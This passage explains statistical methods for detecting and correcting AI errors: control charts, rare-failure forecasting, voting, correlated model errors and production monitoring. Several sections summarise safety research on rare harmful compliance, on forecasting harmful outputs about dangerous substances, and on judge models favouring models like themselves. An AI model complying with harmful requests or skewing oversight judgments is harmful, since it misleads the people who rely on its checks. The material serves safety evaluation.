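A control chart with only the outer limits treats each week separately and so wastes information when a fault adds a few errors every week. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess. For the benefits system, it could use

S(this week) = the larger of 0 and S(last week) + errors this week − 22

The 22 is halfway between the baseline and 24. Because it is slightly above the baseline, the total usually falls back to zero in normal times. If the next four weeks have 25, 24, 21 and 28 errors, the total goes from 0 to 3, 5, 4 and 10. By a standard approximation, an alarm that goes off when the total exceeds 21 gives about as few false alarms as the control chart. But if the average rises to 25, the CUSUM will detect it in about eight weeks, compared with 20 for the control chart. The CUSUM has little advantage for a sudden, large jump in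 errors, because an ordinary chart will catch that almost immediately.

A developer who has just released a new version wants to know as soon as possible whether it is worse, and will be tempted to test the data every week. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a year of them has a 93% chance of at least one. A sequential test avoids this by allowing for repeated looks. In a method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the developer calculates how much more probable each week's count would be if the average were 25 errors than if it were still 20, and multiplies the results together. A week with 22 errors multiplies the product by 0.91, which is slight evidence for the old rate, while a week with 30 multiplies it by 5.4.

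If the average is still 20, the product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the average has risen to 25, the product will reach 20 in about six weeks. Wald's method also has a lower limit, at which the developer stops testing and accepts the new version. Without that limit, a long good spell would make the product tiny, and a fault that appeared later would take a long time to bring it back up. The CUSUM avoids this because its total never goes below zero, so it is better for permanent monitoring.

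### Clusters inside a normal total

All these methods can miss a fault that affects a small share of cases if they follow only the total. Take the week with 22 errors again. When staff sort the errors by circumstance, they find that 5 of the 22 involve payslips from one payroll program. Only 1% of claims include such payslips, so the baseline for them is 1% of 20, or 0.2 errors. The probability of 5 or more is

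1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2²/2 + 0.2³/6 + 0.2⁴/24) ≈ 0.0000023

or about 2 in a million. The remaining 99% of claims produced 17 errors against a baseline of 19.8, a slightly good week that hid the cluster in the total.

But staff didn't pick this payroll program in advance. They may have looked at 1,000 situations, such as payroll programs, local offices, types of family and combinations of these, and the more they looked at, the more likely they were to find a strange result by chance. Multiplying the probability by 1,000 gives an upper limit on the chance that any of them would look this extreme, even if the situations overlap. That limit is about 1 in 440, so the cluster is still very hard to explain by chance, and staff should look for a fault in how the system reads these payslips.

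The 0.2% is the chance of finding such a cluster if errors fall evenly across claims, not the probability that the system has no faults. Errors may never have fallen evenly. If these payslips are harder to read and have always had ten times the normal error rate, they average 2 errors a week, and 5 or more will occur in about 5% of weeks. Nothing new would be wrong, but people with these payslips would have faced the higher error rate all along. Staff therefore need to compare each group with its own history as well as with the tolerated rate.

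The agency could also keep a separate chart for each of the 1,000 situations. Suppose each has a baseline of 0.2 errors a week, and a fault in one of them causes 5 a week. If three errors in a week trigger an alarm, the agency has an 88% chance of catching the fault in its first week, but the charts together will produce more than one false alarm a week. If the trigger is five errors, the charts will produce a false alarm about once in eight years, and detecting the fault will take just under two weeks on average, compared with 20 weeks using a control chart of the total.

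### What a clean record proves

An organisation hopes never to see the most serious errors, but a record with no failures still gives an upper limit on the error rate. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. After n trials with no failures, statisticians can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which they call the rule of three.

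After 300 correct answers in a row, a chatbot could therefore still be wrong 1% of the time. Under the rule, very low targets require much more evidence. The indicative EU figure for fully automated vehicles is one death in 10 million hours, so a company would need 30 million hours without a death to show that its cars meet it. At 4,000 hours per car a year, that would take nine months with a fleet of 10,000 cars and 75 years with a fleet of 100. One death during that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, even if the cars do meet the target.

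*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes the same problem for chatbots. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but if users sent ten billion prompts, about 100 would be of this kind. Under the rule of three, a test of a million prompts with no failures is compatible with a rate of up to 3 failures per million, or 30,000 in ten billion.

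### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

An ordinary test records only whether each query produced a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same queries by estimating each one's probability of producing a failure. A query that fails once in 10,000 attempts and one that fails once in a billion will both almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but the first is more worrying.

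The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and uses only the ten highest scores in the test. These scores tend to rise by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so a straight line through them gives a forecast for a much larger number of queries.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries will again reduce −ln p by a quarter, to 5.2 for 10,000 queries and 3.9 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should then have a chance of e^(−3.9), or about 2%.

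To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In 86% of cases, their forecasts from 900 queries came within a factor of ten of the worst risk among 90,000 queries. Across a wider range of test sizes, they report that 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake, 34% of the time. A simpler method that assumed the scores follow a normal distribution did so 72% of the time.

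Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because researchers can compute it directly from the model. The forecasts remained accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale word. But the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and the larger set always contained the same kind of queries as the test.

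Forecasts on real users' prompts were less reassuring. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic, and measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Such forecasts can fail because a small test may lack a rare kind of prompt that is riskier than anything in it, and a line fitted to the common prompts can't predict how the model will respond to the rare one. They can also fail if the top scores rise faster than a straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining models to make the forecasts more accurate. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this reduced the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

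Researchers can also estimate how often a rare failure occurs by making it more common and correcting for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, which would normally take many thousands of samples. This method measures the risk for a given query, so researchers still have to find out which queries people send.

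A high forecast is a useful warning, but a low one offers little reassurance, because the prompts most likely to make it wrong are the ones nobody thought to include.

### Errors that are too regular

Control charts detect unusual changes, but errors can also be suspicious because they hardly change. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) had an agent carry out an audit procedure on invented company documents. They made 120 sets of ten documents and planted one error in each of 100 of the sets. Adding error-free versions of those 100 gave 220 runs.

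One automated check, which tested whether the data the agent extracted had a basis in the documents, raised an average of 45.7 findings per run, with a standard deviation of only 1.0. If the findings had been independent rare events, the Poisson model would have predicted a standard deviation of about 6.8. Such regularity suggests that the same thing was going wrong every time. The software was in fact treating every document as an invoice, so it looked for invoice fields in bank statements and shipping records.

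A control chart based on these runs would never have raised an alarm, because the fault was already part of the baseline. The fault also made findings from runs with planted errors indistinguishable from findings from runs without them, so an auditor who relied on these checks would have missed all 100.

Findings that recur in a regular pattern point to a shared cause but don't show where it is. Another check raised exactly one finding in every run because of a mistake in the simulator, although the pattern looked like even stronger evidence of a fault in the agent. The simulator had counted hidden Mac files as documents, so it gave the agent's monitor an expected count of 20 instead of 10. The researchers' sorting rules sent 243 of 10,453 findings to humans as serious, and 220 of those came from this mistake.

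Boston and colleagues interpret irregular findings as a sign of problems that vary from run to run, but the irregularity needs to be compared with what chance would produce. Two checks that compared runs with one another averaged 0.44 findings per run, with a standard deviation 1.25 times the average. A Poisson count with that average would have a standard deviation about 1.5 times the average, so these findings were no more irregular than chance.

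The study is a good demonstration but weak evidence about other systems. It tested one agent, which already had two known defects, on synthetic documents. Four of the five authors work for the company Reins AI, and the study includes no data from real use. The authors say that a defect that appears only sometimes, such as on long documents, might hide fewer of the other errors.

### Where the numbers mislead

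Many public lists of AI incidents don't record how much the systems were used. If a list contains 30 incidents with one company's agents and 10 with another's, the first company's agents could be three times as dangerous, or they could have done ten times as much work and have a lower incident rate. Pan and colleagues consider such lists useful for finding similar cases but not for estimating failure rates. They want companies to record how much work agents do, measured in hours or in tool calls (each time an agent operates other software).

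Counts also depend on who reports errors. Suppose claimants appeal against one in ten of the benefits system's wrong decisions, and then a newspaper story prompts them to appeal against one in five. The number of known errors will double even though the software hasn't changed. A fault can stay hidden if it mostly affects people who rarely complain, such as claimants who can't read the rejection letter. Reporting rates also matter legally, because EU medical-device rules can require manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in incidents.

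Choosing a category after seeing the errors can also mislead staff, because the correction for 1,000 searches works only if they know roughly how many situations they considered. Someone studying 22 errors may notice that 4 came from left-handed claimants who applied on a Tuesday, but nobody can count the other combinations that would have seemed just as striking. The best remedy is to test the idea on new data. If the payroll program is a real problem, more errors should appear on its payslips the next week. Three or more would occur by chance only about once in 870 weeks, and this figure needs no correction because staff are now testing only one category.

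Software updates add another difficulty, because errors from different versions may have different causes. A car company that collects 30 million hours without a death over five equally used versions has only 6 million hours with the latest one. For those hours alone, the rule of three gives an upper limit five times the EU figure. Discarding all the earlier evidence would be too strict if the last update only changed the colour of a menu, but the developer needs to show that the update did not affect the relevant behaviour before counting the old hours. A changed prompt, data source or tool can matter as much as a new model. Comparing error counts before and after an update can help show whether a fix worked, provided the exposure and the reporting stayed the same.

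### When one error is enough

Statistical tests are most useful when nobody knows why the errors happened. If investigators can find the mechanism and reproduce the error, they may need only one case to identify a shared fault. Suppose a claimant complains that the benefits system wrongly rejected her, and staff find last year's income limit in the settings. When they rerun the claim, the system rejects it again, but it accepts the claim once they enter this year's limit. A single known error would not stand out on a control chart, but this fault affects every claim with an income between the two limits. If 3% of the 100,000 claims processed each week fall in that range, the system is making 3,000 errors a week.

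One case can be enough because it lets investigators estimate both parts of Pai's formula. They can reproduce the error to measure how often the system goes wrong in that situation, and use traffic records to find how often the situation arises.

If a system chooses its outputs at random, it can pass 20 repeats of the same input and still have a fault. A system that fails on an input 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20. Angell and colleagues tested five small language models on 313 harmful requests. With randomness turned off and one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With randomness turned on and 10,000 answers sampled per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless changes of wording could also alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so investigators should repeat the original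 input exactly before they try variations.

Reproducing an error doesn't by itself prove that the failure is systemic. A determined tester can make almost any language model fail with a strange enough prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that searching for extreme failures shows where and how a model fails but not how probable those failures are. Jones and colleagues add that such searches can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in use. Investigators still have to compare the error's estimated rate with the rate they tolerate.

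A fault that appears only in rare situations can still push the rate of grave errors above the limit. Suppose a driverless car kills a road worker crouching beside a reflective sign, after the fleet has driven 2 million hours. At the EU's indicative rate, a fleet would have an 18% chance of at least one death in that time, so the death alone is weak evidence of a fault. But engineers replay the scene with small variations and find that the software misses the worker in one run out of ten. The fleet's records show that a car meets a similar scene about once in 100,000 hours. The software will therefore miss a worker about once in a million hours. If most of those failures are fatal, this fault alone causes deaths at several times the EU's indicative rate, which covers all causes.

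## Which errors can redundancy and cross-checking correct?

Statistical tests find errors after they happen, but a system can also correct some errors while it runs, before they reach anyone. It can answer a question several times and take the most common answer, have a second model check the first, test the output against fixed rules, or stop and pass the case to a person. In engineering, redundancy means having extra components that can make up for one another's failures. It only helps if the extra component is right when the original is wrong, so it works much better on scattered errors than on shared ones.

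### Why long tasks need correction

Correction matters most when a task has many steps and a single wrong step ruins the result. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are unrelated, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without an error, the agent could average only about 0.7 errors per million steps.

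This calculation is too pessimistic for many real tasks, because agents can sometimes notice a mistake and undo it. Errors may also cluster. Suppose an agent fails at every step of one task in 100 and makes no errors in the other 99. It still gets 99% of steps right, but completes 99% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%. A developer therefore can't predict an agent's success on long tasks from its average error rate per step alone.

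### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three programs answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong 5% of the time, and the system takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two fail or all three do:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Voting has removed about six errors in seven. Now suppose that in 2% of cases all three programs fail together from one cause, such as a badly worded form. Each program is still wrong 5% of the time overall, so in the other 98% of cases it is wrong with probability 0.03/0.98, or about 3.06%. The majority is then wrong in

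0.02 + 0.98 × (3 × 0.0306² × 0.9694 + 0.0306³) ≈ 2.3%

of cases. This is about three times as many errors as before, although no program has become less accurate, and nearly nine in ten of them come from the shared cause. More voters would hardly help. With nine programs, the majority would be wrong in about 3 cases per 100,000 if the errors were independent, but in just over 2% of cases with the shared cause. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a more general kind of correlation, in which the error rate of the majority also has a floor that no number of voters can remove.

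Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. A unanimous answer from the three programs is wrong about once in 6,900 cases if they fail independently, but about once in 46 with the shared cause.

Running a single model several times and taking its most common answer can remove only the errors that vary from run to run. If the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be right, but at 40% a large vote will almost always be wrong, which is worse than a single run. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general limit: as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a large vote even if the model gives it only 40% of the time, as long as no wrong answer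 comes up more than 10% of the time.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how much voting can achieve when errors are scattered. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves, and failed almost every time with more.

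Meyerson and colleagues' system asks for one move at a time. Each request gives the model, GPT-4.1-mini, the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. The system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its errors are the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million steps. That gives a 34% chance of solving the puzzle, and a lead of four raises the chance to 99%. GPT-4.1-mini was wrong less than 1% of the time, so the researchers calculated that a lead of three would be enough, and the system completed every move correctly. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per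 step.

The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text), because such answers were often wrong. If errors were unrelated, the first two votes should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps in the whole puzzle. When the researchers accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, both votes were wrong at many more steps. Discarding those answers removed some of these shared errors, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

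The puzzle is an unusually favourable setting for voting. The researchers supplied the strategy and knew the number of steps in advance, each step had one correct answer, and each request contained everything the model needed to find it. Few steps in a benefits claim are like that. If the instructions contain last year's income limit, every voter will apply it, and voting will not correct the error. The experiment is good evidence that slips in carrying out a plan need not accumulate, but it did not test whether voting can correct a bad plan. Meyerson and colleagues describe extending the method to planning as future work.

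### Programs written separately

Engineers have long hoped to avoid shared faults through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the final output is chosen by a vote among the programs' results. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

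Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities shared failures too. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. Others had overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson concluded that separate development may improve reliability less than the theory predicts, but they did not conclude that it is useless.

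Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

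Voting still helped. The average single program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. All of that benefit came from the 11,844 groups, out of 17,296 possible, that never failed. In each of the other 5,452 groups, at least two of the three programs shared a fault. Those groups must have failed an average of about 416 times, which is worse than the average single program.

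The two teams disagree about why programs shared faults. Knight and Leveson thought the specification did not cause the ones they found. Ron and colleagues traced most of theirs to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. If Ron and colleagues are right, hiring more programmers or using more models would help less than rewriting those parts, because they would all work from the same document.

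*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

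Even if two programs fail independently, it can be impossible to show that they do. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. Suppose two programs each fail in one hour out of 100,000. If they are independent, they will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that joint failures are no more frequent than that would take 30 billion hours of testing without one.

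### Different models, similar mistakes

A developer could instead combine models from different companies, but these often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

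Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and a mistake in the answer key would make several correct models look wrong together. But if most of the models choose the same wrong answer, for whatever reason, they will outvote the ones that are right.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, because two good models will agree often just by being right. Their score is

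(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. Among 130 models, the score rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. If this trend continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

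More recent tests show how little a panel of models can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper estimates how many independent voters n models are worth with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for models that always fail together. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. The invented example with the 2% shared cause happens to have almost exactly the same correlation.

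Kohli's panel of nine models got 72.0% of 1,000 items right, while its best member got 71.8%. If the models had made their errors independently, at the same individual rates, the panel would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

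On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the vote got 84.3% right and the best model 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper treats as a sign that the group "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence, because if each question had four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer about 99% of the time.

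These results are consistent with the benefits that Ron and colleagues and Nogueira and colleagues found, because the studies make different comparisons. A vote usually beats the average voter, but it may not beat the best one. Developers therefore have more reason to use a vote when they can't tell which model is best for a task. If they already know, they may gain little by adding weaker models.

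Asking one model to approach a problem in different ways seems to help even less. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an effort to win a mathematics competition by giving each attempt at a problem a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. The paper concludes that varying the strategy did not work, and that the ability of the underlying model mattered most.

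### Checkers, rules and safe stops

A second model can check the first one's answer instead of voting. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases and the checker catches 80% of the errors, 1% of cases will still be wrong. But a checker that would have made the same mistake will usually approve it. Kim and colleagues used each model's answers as the key for marking other models' work and found that each checker overrated models less accurate than itself. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. A weak checker can therefore introduce errors as well as remove them.

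Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when nine models marked written answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This correlation does not prove that the similarity caused the higher marks.

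A checker is more useful if it fails for different reasons from the system it checks. An ordinary program can test whether the payslips in a claim add up to the stated income, or whether a cited court case exists in a database. The program isn't trained on the same text as the language models, so it can catch a mistake that every model makes. But it can check only what someone has written as a rule, and the rule may be wrong. Checking that a court case exists also doesn't show that the case supports the argument citing it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the reasoning behind each answer instead of just counting votes, which could help when the minority is right.

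Some systems use disagreement only as a signal to stop. Knight and Leveson report that the Airbus A310's flap and slat controls used two programs on different processors. If the outputs differed too much for a set time, the system disconnected, and the crew could land safely with backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Two programs are enough for this because the system doesn't have to determine which one is right. It must have a safe state to fall back to, though. Stopping a train at a red signal is usually safe, but making a patient wait a week for a second opinion may not be.

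A person can also take over when the programs disagree. In the example with the shared cause, suppose the system decides only when all three programs agree. It will pass about 8.7% of cases to staff, but its own wrong decisions will fall only from 2.3% of all cases to 2.0%. Staff never see the errors that all three programs make, because the system passes on only the cases where the programs disagree. They may also miss errors in the cases they do see. To find shared errors, an organisation has to check a sample of the unanimous decisions too.

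### When many firms use the same model

Correlated errors can also do harm when nobody is combining the models. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 5% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, almost no one will be wrongly rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model and it wrongly rejects the same people each time, 5% of qualified applicants will be rejected everywhere. Each employer sees a 5% error rate in both cases and may consider it tolerable. In the second case, the errors are systemic across the market even though they look isolated to each employer.

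Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate a hiring market in which every firm had the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked one of 20 language models at random, about 20% got none. If all the firms used a single model, 75% would get none, because every firm would choose the same quarter. These figures include unsuitable applicants, so they don't measure wrongful rejection. But they show that using different models restores only part of the variety that independent decisions would give.

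The same study found an advantage for some applicants. In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, so the number of people hired was the same whichever models the firms used. When all the firms used one model, the people who got jobs liked them better on average, because the highest-ranked applicants received many offers and could choose. But this average excludes the 30 people who got no job. A shared model also made extra applications less useful. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, but raised it sevenfold when firms ranked people at random. This difference helps people who have little time to apply but hurts anyone the model misjudges, because applying to other firms won't help them much.

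Requiring firms to use different models might not solve the problem. In a simulation that compared the hires with human ratings, firms did worst at hiring the best applicants when they all shared one model chosen at random. They did best when they used the latest models from five companies, even though those models' rankings were more alike than those of models chosen at random. Forcing firms to use worse models for variety could therefore increase total errors.

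Defenders of shared models can reply that a supplier can repair one model for everyone, whereas ten models with ten different faults need ten investigations. Sharing can also make a fault easier to find. Suppose each of ten firms learns of two wrongful rejections a week on average, and a new fault in their shared model doubles that number. A single firm would see four or more in about one week in seven even without the fault, so seeing four would give it little reason to investigate. If the firms combined their reports, they would see about 40 a week instead of 20, and without the fault they would see 40 or more only about once in 19,000 weeks.

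This is a strong reply if somebody combines the firms' data. Otherwise, a shared fault can stay below every firm's threshold for years. Kim and colleagues note that laws such as New York City's Local Law 144 require companies to audit hiring algorithms, but that researchers have rarely studied what happens when several firms share one. A repair also changes only future decisions, so each firm would still have to reconsider the people it has already rejected.

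## How are errors found once a system is in use?

Cross-checks stop some errors, but people have to find the rest among the system's ordinary output. These errors are harder to notice than a crash because the software keeps running and its wrong answers look normal. Engineers call this a silent failure. For example, a claimant wrongly refused benefits gets the same letter as someone whose income really is too high.

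### Logs, test cases and drift

Logs record what a system received, what it produced and, for an agent, which tools it used. Automated checks can search them for crashes, missing fields or payments above the legal maximum. These checks cover every case with little effort, but they miss errors that break no rule, such as a misread income that falls within the normal range. Checks on final answers can also miss problems in earlier steps. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) warn in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, that an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action.

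A language model can check things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a clinical note matches what happened in the consultation. But a model that is good at spotting false statements may still overlook omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested five kinds of remedy, including different instructions and more votes, and none made the models usable for finding omissions in a single note. To notice a missing allergy, the checker has to know that the note should mention one, whereas a false statement is already on the page to check.

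Operators can also keep running cases with known answers through the live system. If a benefits agency does this every night with 200 old claims, it will quickly notice when an update makes the software reject claims it used to accept. The test will miss faults that affect only claims unlike those 200. It can also go out of date. If the income limit changes and nobody corrects the expected answers, software that still uses last year's limit will pass.

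Drift measures compare the system's recent inputs or outputs with those from an earlier period. They are useful because they don't require knowing the correct answers, which may take years to arrive for a loan or a cancer diagnosis. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, gives the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software became much worse when the coronavirus pandemic began in 2020, because hospitals had very different patients. A drift measure could have shown that the patients had changed, but not how many predictions were wrong. Drift can also be harmless. If more people with high incomes apply for a low-income benefit, software that assesses the claims should reject more of them.

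Errors can also increase without any visible drift. When the income limit changes but the software's settings do not, some decisions become wrong even though the claims and decisions look the same as before. Engineers call this change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers "concept drift". Naveed and colleagues found monitoring of it in only two of the sources they reviewed.

There is little evidence about how well most monitoring tools work. Of the 78 sources in the review that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. Naveed and colleagues found the evidence especially weak for generative AI, where much of it consists of vendors' claims.

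### Audits, complaints and outside researchers

An organisation needs to audit a random sample of cases to learn how often a system is wrong in those nobody has questioned. Suppose auditors take 500 of the 100,000 claims that a benefits system handles in a week and decide them again without seeing the software's decisions. If they disagree with the software in five cases and are right each time, the system is probably making about 1,000 errors a week, even if claimants have reported only 20. Because the sample is small, the true number could be from about 300 to 2,300.

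Random audits are poor at finding rare errors. If a system errs at a tolerated rate of 1 in 5,000 decisions, a weekly sample of 500 would contain an error only about one week in ten. By the rule of three, 500 correct decisions show only that the error rate is below 0.6%, which is 30 times the tolerated rate. Auditors would need 15,000 correct decisions to show that the system meets its target. They can find more of the serious errors by sampling high-risk claims more heavily, but they then need to correct for this when they estimate the overall error rate.

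Complaints and appeals best reveal harm that people can see and have a reason to contest. A claimant who receives too little money may appeal, but one who receives too much probably won't. A patient can't complain about a tumour that neither she nor her doctor knows about. People may even like a wrong answer, especially one that flatters them.

Staff who overrule a system provide another record of possible errors. They may know things missing from the data, such as that a local employer always sends its payslips late. They can also notice problems in how the software fits into their work, which technical checks tend to miss. Price reports that most of the problems with AI devices reported to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medical regulator, were technical faults, but that problems with human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm patients. A low rate of overrides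 is hard to interpret, because the software may be good or the staff may have stopped checking it.

Outside researchers don't share the developer's assumptions, so they are good at finding behaviour the developer never thought to test. They can also compare products from several companies. But they usually see only their own interactions or records users give them, so they can rarely say how common an error is.

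### Estimating what everyone missed

Two independent reviews of the same cases can give an estimate of how many errors neither found. Suppose the first review finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second review found half of the errors that the first one did. If it also found half of all errors, there must be about 60:

total ≈ 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together, the reviews found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. With numbers this small, chance could move the estimate by about 10 in either direction.

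The method assumes that the second review is no more likely to find an error the first review found than one it missed. In practice, both reviews tend to find the obvious errors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose there are another 40 errors that neither review can detect. The reviews would still find 40 and 30, with 20 in common, and the formula would still give 60, although the true total would be 100. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers concentrate on different things. If one mainly checks sums and the other mainly looks for missing documents, they might have only 10 errors in common, and the formula would give 120.

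Planting errors avoids some of this problem because the testers know how many there are. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, and comparing the systems' lists would not have revealed them.

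Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real ones a checker misses. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on published AI research. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. In a separate test, it found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. If real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, the 60 papers contained about 438 (263 / 0.6), and the checker missed about 175. But real mistakes may be harder to find, because the papers' authors and reviewers have already overlooked them. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

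### How well people catch errors

Human reviewers often miss most planted errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in controlled trials, scientific reviewers found a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted, and that training helped little. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a similar result, in which physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients found about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions. People and language models may therefore miss different errors, which is a reason to use both, although the experiments used different tasks.

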